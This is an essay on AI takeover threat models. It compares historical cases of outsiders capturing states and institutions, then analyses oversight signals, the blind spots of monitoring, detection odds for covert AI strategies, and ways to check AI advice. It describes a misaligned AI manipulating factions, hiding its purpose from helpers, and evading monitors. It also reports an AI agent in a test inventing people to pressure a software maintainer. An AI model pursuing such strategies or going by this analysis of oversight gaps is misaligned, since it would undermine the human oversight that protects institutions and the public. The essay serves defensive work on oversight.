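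Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades. He predicted that there would be a third case before he looked for one, and then found Afonso. When readers stressed the role of smallpox, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave that June, he estimated that six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, as Pizarro and Cortés nearly did.

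Historians give much more of the credit to local people. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the force besieging the city. Most of the rest were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many had been subjects of the empire. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and of Aztec tactics, food, and a safe place to retreat to.

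The Tlaxcaltecs knew whom they were helping, but they misjudged what would follow. According to Carballo, a victorious city-state in central Mexico normally taxed the people it had defeated and left their politics and religion alone. Spain wanted direct control. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, partly by reminding the Spanish king of its loyalty, but it had helped replace one empire with a more intrusive one.

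The allies could also leave. In late June 1521, the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68 more, about a tenth of the Spanish force. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home and came back in July, when the defenders were starving and had retreated to one district of the city. Restall adds that only about a thousand Spaniards were in Mexico when the siege ended, and that two local city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were well placed to take over the region. He dates the conquest from 1517 to 1547. So the allies could probably have driven the Spaniards out in 1521, although more Spaniards would have come.

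In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist Jason Sharman goes further, arguing that European expansion before the Industrial Revolution owed little to new weapons and tactics. Europeans succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to Asian and African powers too strong to fight. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education review of Restall's earlier book on the conquest, accuses Restall of sometimes attacking straw men.

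Kokotajlo and the historians agree that Cortés needed allies, and disagree mainly about who was using whom. If Kokotajlo is right, the danger is an AI clever enough to play human factions against each other. If Restall is right, the factions may be mostly responsible for their own capture, because they bring a powerful outsider into their war, each expecting to gain from it. This is more worrying in one way, because the outsider wouldn't need to be especially cunning.

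### The East India Company in Bengal

The British East India Company, a trading firm, took control of Bengal, the richest province of the Mughal empire, in about eight years. A century after its founding, it had only 35 permanent employees at its head office, according to Open Magazine's *The First Predator*. But it also had forts, soldiers and a charter that allowed it to wage war.

*Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, an article by the historian William Dalrymple in Outlook India, describes how the East India Company's takeover of Bengal began. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers, handled Bengal's revenues and had helped put its previous ruler on the throne. His successor, Siraj ud-Daula, demanded 30 million rupees from them and struck the head of the family when he said it was impossible. In March 1757, the Company's commander, Robert Clive, was about to take his troops back to Madras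 when the bankers' envoys asked him to join a coup. The French commander in Bengal wrote that without the bankers the English "would never have carried out what they have".

That June, Clive met Siraj's army at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against roughly 50,000. Siraj suspected one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, but needed his troops. Mir Jafar and two other commanders kept their men out of the battle, and Siraj fled. The Company made Mir Jafar the new ruler, then replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who turned against it. In 1764 the Company defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, including the Mughal emperor. The next year the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

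This is capture in the strict sense, because Bengal still had a ruler, a court and tax collectors, but they now served a company in London. Like the Tlaxcaltecs, the bankers had known whom they were dealing with. They expected to replace one ruler with another they could manage, as they had done before. Mir Qasim had the two heads of the bankers' family killed in 1763, and in 1782 the Company made another banking house the government's banker.

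Bengal also shows how an outsider can use borrowed power to build its own. Indian states caught up with European military methods in about twenty years and badly defeated the Company in 1779 and 1780. By then, money mattered more than tactics. Dalrymple puts the Company's yearly surplus from Bengal at 25 million rupees by the end of the century, about twenty times what Mahadji Scindia, one of its main rivals, could raise from his home territory. Bankers across India competed to lend to the Company because it paid its debts. Its army grew from 115,000 men to 155,000 within a few years of 1798, and to 195,000 in the following decade.

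According to a Lowy Institute review of his book on the Company, Dalrymple thinks an alliance of three Indian powers would have completely defeated it after 1780 if they had stayed together. Instead, the Company eventually lost power to the British government, not to the people of Bengal. The government had rescued it from bankruptcy in 1773, and took over its territories after the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857.

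### How industries capture their regulators

Unlike the conquerors, ordinary industries have no armies, but the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that they can still use the state's power. He claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

One of Stigler's examples was America's limit on oil imports, which he said cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Spread over about 200 million Americans, that was roughly $25 each, too little to make most people study oil policy. A few companies stood to gain a great deal, so they had reason to lobby. He thought voters would reject such a limit if they understood it and voted on it directly. But voting on every such question would be impractical, so people leave decisions to representatives, whom a small, organised group can influence.

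According to Stigler, an industry usually wants favorable rules from the government rather than money. If the government subsidized oil refiners, new refiners would enter the business to get a share. Rules that keep rivals out are more useful, and Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will seek them. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since 1938. Industries also want the state to fix prices and hold back competing products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that competed with trains by serving two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

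A misaligned AI could have a similar interest. A rival AI might expose it or make it replaceable, so rules that kept other developers out of the market could help it more than a large budget. Its developer might want the same rules for commercial reasons and lobby for them without prompting. Officials would then see a company protecting its profits, as they would expect.

Stigler's theory has held up better as a warning than as a general law. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket, which is published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five weaknesses, starting with overclaiming. In their chapter on Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese note that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate the idea with it.

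Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture far too readily. They give the example of a son who argues bitterly with his father days before someone murders the father. Investigators would be right to look at the son, but the argument alone would not be enough to convict him. Similarly, a regulator taking a job with a company he once regulated is reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove capture.

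Much of the classic evidence of capture is indirect. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign that railways had captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. An economist took large textile firms' acceptance of a safety rule as a sign that the rule protected them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have survived because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public liked it.

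Their definition, which Wallach quotes in a review, requires regulation to move repeatedly away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A regulator that is merely lazy or understaffed doesn't count as captured. This distinction is close to the one between co-option and handover, and just as hard to apply from outside. If a government adopted a series of rules that suited an AI, an investigator would still need to show that the AI had worked to get them in order to establish capture. Diagnosing capture whenever an AI's advice benefited it would raise so many false alarms that officials might stop listening.

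### Buying the state

Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's World Bank paper *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000) made capture easier to measure by using a 1999 survey of company managers in 22 countries that had recently left communism. The paper defined state capture as shaping the rules themselves by paying officials. It distinguished this from ordinary bribery, which concerns how officials apply the rules, and from influence, the ability to shape rules without paying.

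The firms most inclined to pay officials for favourable rules were often new ones. Large older firms with ties to the state already had influence and didn't need to pay for it. New firms faced weak courts and insecure property, so they bought protection directly from officials. An AI would start in a similar position, because it has no legal rights and has to rely on others for protection. In countries where capture was common, the firms that practised it grew faster, whereas petty bribery brought no clear benefit.

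Capture varied widely between countries with similar pasts. Firms were asked whether the buying of six kinds of official decision, from laws to court rulings, had affected their business. On average across the six, 7% of firms in Hungary and 41% in Azerbaijan said it had. Managers may have exaggerated or kept quiet, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the large difference is evidence against the idea that any determined outsider can buy any state.

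The Gupta brothers moved from India to South Africa in the 1990s and built a computer business. They became friends and business partners of the family of Jacob Zuma, who was president from 2009 to 2018. An inquiry led by the judge Raymond Zondo concluded in 2022 that Zuma had helped the brothers gain control over parts of the state. It traced about 57 billion rand (roughly $3.5 billion) of tainted public spending, nearly all of it by the state railway and electricity companies. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

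The Guptas worked mostly by choosing who held which job. In 2010, the government's head of communications, Themba Maseko, refused to direct public advertising to the family's newspaper, and he lost his post a few months later. In 2015, the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said the family had offered him the top job at the ministry and 600 million rand to cooperate. He refused. Kastner's fictional AI gains power in much the same way, by replacing a president's advisers with people loyal to its chief executive.

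Many people noticed the capture early. In 2013, a plane carrying guests to a Gupta wedding landed at a military air base and caused a national scandal, but Zuma stayed in office for nearly five more years. The scheme collapsed only after Jonas spoke publicly in 2016, an independent public investigator published a report, and journalists obtained a huge cache of leaked emails. Zuma's own party then forced him out. South Africa could reverse the capture because the Guptas had never controlled the courts, the press or the whole ruling party. It has had less success holding the people responsible to account. The brothers left the country, and in 2023 the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of them.

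### Getting in under a false identity

North Korea has placed thousands of its computer programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies, where they use stolen or invented identities and send most of their pay home. Governments estimate that they earned up to $800 million in 2024. The security firm CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases in the year to mid-2025, over three times the previous year's total. Amazon reported in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

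The programmers rely on employers who hire them without knowing who they are, and on people inside the target country who receive the company laptops and keep them connected, so that the work seems to come from there. Christina Chapman ran one such operation from her home in Arizona. It served workers who had jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. In February 2026, another court sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supplied stolen identities, to five years.

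Companies that caught the workers had often already hired them. In July 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 hired a man who had passed four video interviews and a background check. His new laptop began loading malicious software almost as soon as it arrived, and the company's security team spotted it. Many others did the work they were paid for, which gave their employers little reason to look more closely.

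This is the nearest human precedent for an AI that works through ordinary jobs, and it continues despite years of arrests and warnings. The programmers have gained salaries, stolen data and sometimes a chance at extortion, but not control of the companies. Getting inside an institution is much easier than controlling what it does, and an employer who discovers one of these programmers can cut off his access the same day.

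Whoever attacked XZ Utils sought a position with more authority. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had spoken about his mental health. Other accounts, probably belonging to the same person or group, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin gradually did, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden way to break into computers running it.

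Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. While testing something else, he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He announced his discovery on 29 March 2024, before the new version had reached most widely used systems, and maintainers removed it within days. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

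The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, needed the trust of one tired maintainer and spent more than two years gaining it. In July 2026, the AI agent in AISI's test also invented people to press a maintainer, but it expected results within hours and failed. Patience seems to explain much of the difference in outcome, though a different maintainer might also have refused Jia Tan.

### Two failures

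Followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh came closer than the other groups to building their own means. In 1981 they bought a 64,000-acre ranch in Oregon for $5.75 million and built a city there called Rajneeshpuram, with its own airport and police. They also took over the council of Antelope, a nearby town of about 50 people, by moving in enough voters.

Wasco County was much bigger. Before the 1984 county election, the group brought in thousands of homeless people from around the country and tried to register them to vote. Some of its leaders also contaminated salad bars in the county's main town as a trial run for making voters too ill to vote, and 751 people became sick. Officials then required new voters to attend hearings before they could register, and the plan failed.

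The open build-up had turned the neighbours hostile from the start, but the poisoning took a year to come to light. Health investigators first suspected careless restaurant workers. In September 1985, Rajneesh publicly accused his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, who had fled to Europe. Police found the evidence when they searched the ranch. Rajneesh left the United States after pleading guilty to immigration offences, the city emptied, and Antelope's residents regained control of their town.

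The Church of Scientology kept its infiltration of the US government secret from the beginning. In 1973 it started a programme to remove unfavourable information about itself from government files. Members took clerical jobs at agencies including the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, and copied thousands of documents. In 1976, a librarian in a Washington courthouse became suspicious of two men using the photocopier at night, and FBI agents questioned them. One of them, Michael Meisner, went into hiding with the church's help. Church officials later held him under guard, but in 1977 he escaped and told the FBI about the programme. The FBI raided church offices within weeks, and courts convicted eleven people, including the founder's wife.

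The church wanted the IRS to treat it as a tax-exempt religion. Its infiltrators could read the government's files, but only senior officials or a court could grant the exemption. The infiltration led to prison sentences. The church eventually got the exemption in 1993 through open pressure, after years of lawsuits and a negotiated settlement.

### The cases side by side

Regulatory capture and the post-communist survey each cover many companies, so the table includes only cases with an identifiable group of newcomers.

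| Case | Started with | Whose cooperation it needed | Time to main gain | What gave it away | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | About 500 men, steel weapons, horses | Tlaxcala and other local states, knowingly | Just over 2 years | Little to hide, but allies misjudged his aims | Allies probably could in 1521 |
| East India Company in Bengal | Trading posts, a small army, a charter | Bankers and army commanders, knowingly | 8 years | Siraj suspected the plot but needed the plotters | Rivals nearly did in 1780, and Britain took over after 1857 |
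| Guptas in South Africa | A business and a friendship with Zuma | The president and appointed managers | Under 9 years | Officials who refused, leaked emails | Yes, mostly, though much of the money is gone |
| North Korean IT workers | Skills, stolen identities, a state's backing | Employers unknowingly, laptop hosts | Weeks per job | Malicious software, odd connections, arrests | Each employer can, but the scheme continues |
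| XZ Utils | An online account | One maintainer, unknowingly | Over 2 years | A half-second delay | Yes, within days |
| Rajneeshpuram | Money, land, devoted followers | County voters and officials, who refused | Never won the county | Open build-up, then the leader's accusation | Yes, within months |
| Scientology | Members willing to infiltrate | Agencies that hired them unknowingly | About 3 years of access | A librarian, then a defector | Yes |

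The groups that got the most control, in Mexico and Bengal, hid the least about who they were. Their helpers had their own weapons or money and chose to join. The groups that relied on lying about who they were gained access quickly but very little authority, and they lost it soon after someone exposed them. With only seven cases, this may be a coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that people who knowingly choose a side have a stake in its success, while those who learn they were tricked usually stop helping.

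### Known cases are a biased sample

Historians can study a secret takeover only if someone discovered it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups secretly try to capture institutions. Forty succeed undetected, 20 succeed but are later exposed, 10 fail in public, and 30 give up unnoticed. The historical record would then contain only the 30 exposed cases, an exposure rate of 100%, when the true rate was 30%. For the same reason, the table can't be used to estimate how often covert capture gets caught. XZ Utils was a near miss, which suggests that similar attacks may have succeeded elsewhere.

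The open conquests have the opposite problem, in that their failures are more easily forgotten. People remember Cortés because he won. Kokotajlo describes other expeditions that starved, and most of those are little known. Winners also wrote much of the record. Spanish veterans stressed their small numbers to claim rewards, and the Tlaxcaltecs later played down their early battles against Cortés to look loyal.

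People may also stop recognizing capture if it lasts long enough. They rarely call a dynasty an occupation after three hundred years, and they see a company that wrote its industry's rules decades ago as simply part of the industry. Overlooking these lasting cases makes capture seem easier to reverse than it is.

### How an AI would differ from a human captor

Every captor in these cases needed the people it ruled to stay alive and keep working. The Spaniards needed farmers and miners, and the Company needed Bengal's taxpayers. This gave their subjects a little protection, but the Company still collected taxes through the Bengal famine of 1770, which by many estimates killed millions. A misaligned AI that could replace its workers with robots would lack even this reason for restraint. The cases are therefore a fair guide only to an AI that still depends on people.

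Human captors also age, quarrel and sometimes go to prison. Cortés had to defeat a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Rajneesh and Sheela turned on each other. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would coordinate better than the conquistadors, who won despite fighting among themselves. An AI doesn't grow old, but its developer may replace it within a year, whereas the Company needed eight years in Bengal. The Company is a better comparison than any of these individuals, because it kept pursuing profit through several generations of employees.

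The greatest difference is that an AI could run many copies at once. Clive could bargain with only one group of plotters at a time, and messages to London took months. Copies of an AI could advise every ministry in a country at the same time and pursue the same aim in each. North Korea's thousands of workers come closest to this, but they are separate people who need training and may defect. Copies of one model would be unlikely to betray each other for money.

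However, the copies would also share weaknesses. A company that exposes one North Korean worker learns little about the next, but investigators who caught one copy of an AI could test the same model in a laboratory and suspect every other copy at once. An AI that runs on its developer's computers also leaves records of a kind that sixteenth-century conspirators did not, though these would help expose it only if somebody independent read them.

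Finally, the Aztecs and Incas had no stories about earlier conquistadors to learn from, whereas people have been arguing about AI takeover for decades. That should help, although the Indian states knew a great deal about the East India Company by 1780 and still could not hold an alliance together against it.

### Which lessons survive

The most robust lesson is that a weak newcomer can gain a lot of power where established groups distrust each other more than they distrust the newcomer. This lesson doesn't depend on human lifespans or on hidden cases, since the alliances in Mexico and Bengal were known at the time. It also fits Shulman's scenario, in which a government accepts an AI's offer because it fears that a rival will. An AI would find it easier to work through a country with deep internal conflicts, or through two countries in an arms race, than through a united country.

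Helpers who know whom they are helping can still badly misjudge what will happen next. The Tlaxcaltecs and the Jagat Seths both judged the newcomers by the rules of local politics. People who made a deal with an AI might likewise assume that it wanted what a human partner would want, such as wealth or status, and would stop once it had them.

Bengal supports the idea that working through people can be a step towards independent power. The Company used borrowed money and local allies to gain Bengal's taxes in 1765, then used the taxes to pay for an army that few could challenge. For people trying to stop such a process, the important date was 1765, not 1803, when the army took Delhi. An AI might reach the equivalent point when it controls an income that nobody else can cut off.

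The cases provide much less evidence about whether an AI would prefer to build its own means. None of these groups could have built a robot workforce, so they had to rely on people. Rajneeshpuram offers a little evidence that an open build-up provokes neighbours, but the group's crimes did more to destroy it than its buildings did.

People who were free to refuse or to ask an awkward question often exposed the plots, as Jonas did in his ministry, Freund at his computer, and the librarian in Washington. None of them was employed to catch the plot they exposed. Institutions that replace such people with copies of one AI would lose this protection, even if the AI did the rest of their work better.

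## Which warning signs each route would give

An AI that built its own factories would need machines, land and electricity, and people would have many chances to notice it acquiring them. An AI that worked through a bank or a ministry might need little beyond the job it already had there. An oversight signal is anything observable that could alert people to an AI acting against their interests. Governments and companies created most of today's signals for other purposes, such as stopping smugglers and catching fraud.

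*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes two threats that roughly match the two routes. In one, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and equipment. In the other, an institution deliberately installs an agent, which then goes further than its operators intended. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as computer security and intelligence. When they published in June, they had no confirmed real case of lost control on which to test their methods.

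### What existing signals measure

The ratings in this table are judgements based on what each signal records.

| Signal | What it measures | If an AI builds its own means | If an AI works through institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and computing purchases | Who buys advanced chips or rents many of them | Strong | Weak, because the institution is already a customer |
| Power use | Electricity drawn at a site | Strong for data centres and factories | Almost none |
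| Orders for sensitive materials | Who buys dangerous chemicals or biological material | Strong for a laboratory or weapons | Almost none |
| Network monitoring | Unusual connections and data transfers | Strong if the AI copies itself elsewhere | Weak, because its access is authorised |
| Model testing | What a model does in situations that testers set up | Some, mainly about ability | Some, but few tests last long enough to show slow influence |
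| Payment checks | Who is paying, and whether the payment looks criminal | Some, for large purchases | Weak, because the payments are ordinary |
| Company ownership records | Which people own or control a company | Some, by linking companies that buy equipment | Weak, because a truthful record names a person |
| Lobbying disclosure | Paid contacts between lobbyists and officials | Some, if the AI needs permits or land | Some, but advice from an official's own AI doesn't count |
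| Audits | Whether accounts and procedures are in order | Some | Some, if auditors examine decisions as well as accounts |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders notice and will report | Strong while people do the building | Strong if somebody knows or suspects |

Chip controls are useful against smuggling but cover very little else. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had ended up in a forbidden country. The check could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a location signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said people from Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately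 that they could do it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows up to a year before the requirement starts and doesn't require inspections to be random.

Congress had not settled the matter by early December. On the 3rd, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the annual defence bill. Even if they all pass, a chip that stays in its approved data centre will satisfy the location check whatever the AI running on it is doing. A US export rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) goes a little further for some sales to China, requiring the final recipient to check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. But a government department that rents computing power for its AI adviser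 is an authorised customer.

Power use is also a better warning sign of an AI building its own means than of one working through institutions. Nobody can connect a one-gigawatt data centre to the grid without the utility knowing, and a 2025 Texas law sets extra conditions for new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. But an AI that persuades a ministry to change its budget uses about as much electricity as one that helps the ministry write letters.

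Network monitoring could do more. The most capable models mostly run at a small number of cloud providers, and an agent that relies on one of these models has to contact a provider every time it reasons. Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to look for an agent operating outside its developer's control. They also think outsiders have little chance of spotting unexpected copies of an AI, though a regulator with access to the providers' records would have a good chance. Neither monitoring traffic nor checking records helps much with an AI inside a bank, because the traffic between the bank and its provider is part of the service the bank pays for.

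Model testing is the only technical signal that directly measures what an AI tends to do. Before deployment, it could reveal a model's willingness to deceive people, as AISI's simulations did with GPT-6 Astra. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests, that few independent evaluators check developers' results, and that people can modify openly available models with little oversight.

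### Rules that look for a person

The checks on money, companies and lobbying all trace activity to a person. They work well when a criminal is hiding behind a company, but are much less useful when the records name the right person and that person is following an AI's advice.

The US government has also stopped collecting much of this information. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, who owned or controlled them. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies in a temporary rule. A final rule made the exemption permanent from 14 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*), and FinCEN will delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership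 Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Some companies formed abroad and registered in a US state still have to report their foreign owners.

The rule change makes it harder to see that several companies buying robots or land have the same owner. The change matters less for an AI that works through existing institutions. Under the old rules, the record for Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco would have correctly named the people behind Andon Labs, but it would not have mentioned that an AI agent hired the staff.

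Exporters still have to investigate ownership themselves. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) advises them to find out who ultimately owns each customer, because the chip licensing rules apply according to where a company is headquartered, even if it operates elsewhere. This checks for links to particular countries, so it may not detect a customer controlled by an AI, which has no nationality.

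Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. FinCEN received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up in detail. A bank can recognise patterns typical of fraud or money laundering, but a hospital's payment to its usual software supplier fits none of them, even if the software recommended the payment.

Under American law, people whom a client pays to contact officials generally count as lobbyists if they make more than one such contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Their employers report the clients, the issues and the sums. If a misaligned AI got its developer to lobby for favourable rules, these reports would show only the developer's lobbying. If the AI was advising the officials directly, as in Kastner's scenario, the law would require no disclosure.

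Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking in public records for the effects of an AI's advice. Contracts might go to fewer and fewer suppliers, or small amendments might gradually widen what the AI was allowed to do. Many governments have decades of such records, so analysts could look for changes that began when an AI arrived. The paper is inconsistent about how well this would work. Its summary says people can monitor an AI inside an institution with current methods, but its detailed analysis says public information is unlikely to reveal the problem directly. The more cautious statement seems right, because a new minister or a shortage of parts can also change who gets contracts.

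In the paper's example, a defence ministry gives an AI control of its supplies. The AI changes routes and suppliers over six months and has a reasonable explanation whenever anyone asks. The ministry discovers the damage only when troops in combat run short. Every order is authorised, so a security system looking for intruders would not detect anything. An AI inside an institution becomes easier to detect if it starts acquiring computing power or accounts elsewhere, because it then leaves the kind of evidence an escaped agent would.

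### The arithmetic of being caught

The two routes take different amounts of time and attract different amounts of attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI needs 24 months to build its own means and has a 5% risk of discovery each month. Its chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. If working through institutions takes 60 months but carries a monthly risk of only 1%, the chance is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

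That calculation leaves out helpers who confess. If the AI has 200 knowing helpers and each has a 1% chance of talking during the five years, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The overall chance of staying hidden falls to about 7%, much lower than for building. The two routes have the same chance of staying hidden at about 62 knowing helpers.

The comparison also depends heavily on the monthly risk of detection. If better oversight raised that risk from 1% to 2% for the institutional route, an AI with no knowing helpers would have about a 30% chance of staying hidden. That is almost the same as its chance if it built its own means, so the institutional route would lose its advantage.

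In the example, any discovery ends the plan, which understates the AI's chances. People who found a half-built robot factory could close it, but after a confession at one company, the AI might lose only its position there, unless investigators then examined the same model everywhere else.

### Why large conspiracies leak

The 1% chance that a helper talks is a guess, so it is worth comparing with an estimate from real secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. In his model, N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the secret is out after t years is

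L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here φ is roughly the chance that at least one of the N people gives the secret away in a given year. Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets:

- the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which lasted about 6 years before Edward Snowden revealed it
- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, for about 25 years after an effective treatment existed
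- unreliable forensic testing at the FBI, which he dates from 6 years before its exposure

He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave yearly leak rates from about 4 to 245 per million people. About 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure at the lowest rate, but only about 42 could at the highest.

For 200 people over five years, the formula gives a leak risk of about 0.4% at the lowest rate and 21% at the highest, compared with 87% from the invented figures above. If Grimes's rates are right, knowing helpers are much less of a danger to an AI than the example suggests. The two routes would be equally risky with about 550 helpers at his highest rate, or about 33,000 at his lowest.

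However, his rates are probably too low for people who actually know a secret. For PRISM he counted all of the NSA's roughly 30,000 staff, although he accepted that far fewer would have known about the programme. If 1,000 knew, the rate per person was about 30 times higher. He used the larger number to give conspiracies the best possible chance of staying secret, so the estimates suit his argument better than this one.

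Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the true leak rate may instead be lower, because Grimes used only exposed secrets. This biases his sample in the same way as the known cases of capture. Three very different cases are also too few to establish a typical rate. Together, these objections leave the break-even number very uncertain.

Hagen also cites another philosopher, M Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, had taken no part in the misconduct. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job in the health service, and the study had been appearing in medical journals all along. An AI's helpers might therefore expose it out of conscience, but so might colleagues who come across something wrong.

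*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extended the model to conspiracies that gain members over time, which suits an AI that recruits gradually. If the number of knowing helpers rose steadily from zero to 200 over five years, the leak risk at Grimes's highest rate would be about 11%, compared with 21% if all 200 knew from the start. The newer paper also measures time in weeks. This shortens the predicted life of very large conspiracies, because the formula caps expected leaks at one per unit of time, but it hardly matters for a few hundred people.

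Unknowing helpers change the result more than any of these adjustments, because someone who doesn't know a secret can't confess it. Grimes says only people who know about a deception count towards N. With the original invented figures, the AI's chance of staying hidden rises from 7% to about 49% if only 10 of its 200 helpers know its purpose.

The other 190 could still notice something odd. If each had a 0.2% chance of reporting something that led to the AI's discovery, the chance of staying hidden would fall to about 34%, only slightly better than with building. The AI's secrecy therefore depends more on how many of the people working for it know its purpose, and how many would report something strange, than on how many there are in total.

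### Similar advice in unrelated places

If many organisations were advised by copies of one AI, the copies might push them all in the same direction, for example towards one supplier or away from the same kind of check. Nobody inside a single organisation could see this pattern, but someone comparing several might.

RealPage's rent-setting software is a commercial precedent. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that many competing American landlords were using it. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the software helped landlords coordinate their prices, and the company settled in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Investigators needed to show only that supposedly independent decisions had a common source, not that the software had aims of its own.

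AI systems often agree without colluding, because they learn from similar data. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong in one large test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. So two ministries could get the same bad advice even if they used models from rival companies.

Suppose a regulator compares advice in 10,000 groups of organisations, and in 10 of them an AI is pursuing a hidden aim. This comparison detects 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other groups. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of alarms are real. If each alarm takes two people a week to investigate, investigating them all would take the pair about four years.

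A follow-up check with the same accuracy would leave about 8 real cases and 4 false ones, a manageable number, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But the two checks would tend to make the same mistakes if they used the same AI model or relied on records that the suspected AI had written.

The comparison also requires organisations to share confidential advice with someone they trust. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body that would be independent of the AI industry, including financially. It could start with public records and use AI safety institutes to get information that companies keep private.

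*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* proposes a different warning sign, an AI that appeals to different audiences with different messages, which its author regards as a sign of an attempt at control. But the author suspects that political parties and organised religions largely work this way too, so the false-alarm problem would be at least as bad.

### Checking decisions against people's own judgement

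An organisation can give some of its decisions to people who haven't seen the AI's answer and compare the results. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first is a weak check on it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists got 82% right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

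Independent reviews take a lot of time if harmful decisions are rare. Suppose that 2% of an AI's decisions serve a hidden aim and that reviewers recognise half of those they see. They would have to review about 300 decisions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At two hours each, that is 600 hours of skilled work. A bank could review its largest loans this way, but not every payment.

Reviewers will also object to many good decisions, because experts disagree with each other. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company where two underwriters pricing the same case typically differed by about 55%. A single disagreement with an AI is therefore very weak evidence that it is pursuing its own goals. The evidence is much stronger if a long series of disputed decisions all favour the same supplier or all give the AI more authority,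 although a flaw in its training could also lead an AI to favour a supplier.

### Running without the AI

A hospital could test whether its staff still have the skills and authority to take over from its AI by switching it off for a day or handing one department back to them. Banks in the European Union already have to plan how they would leave important technology suppliers, but a plan doesn't show whether the staff can still do the work.

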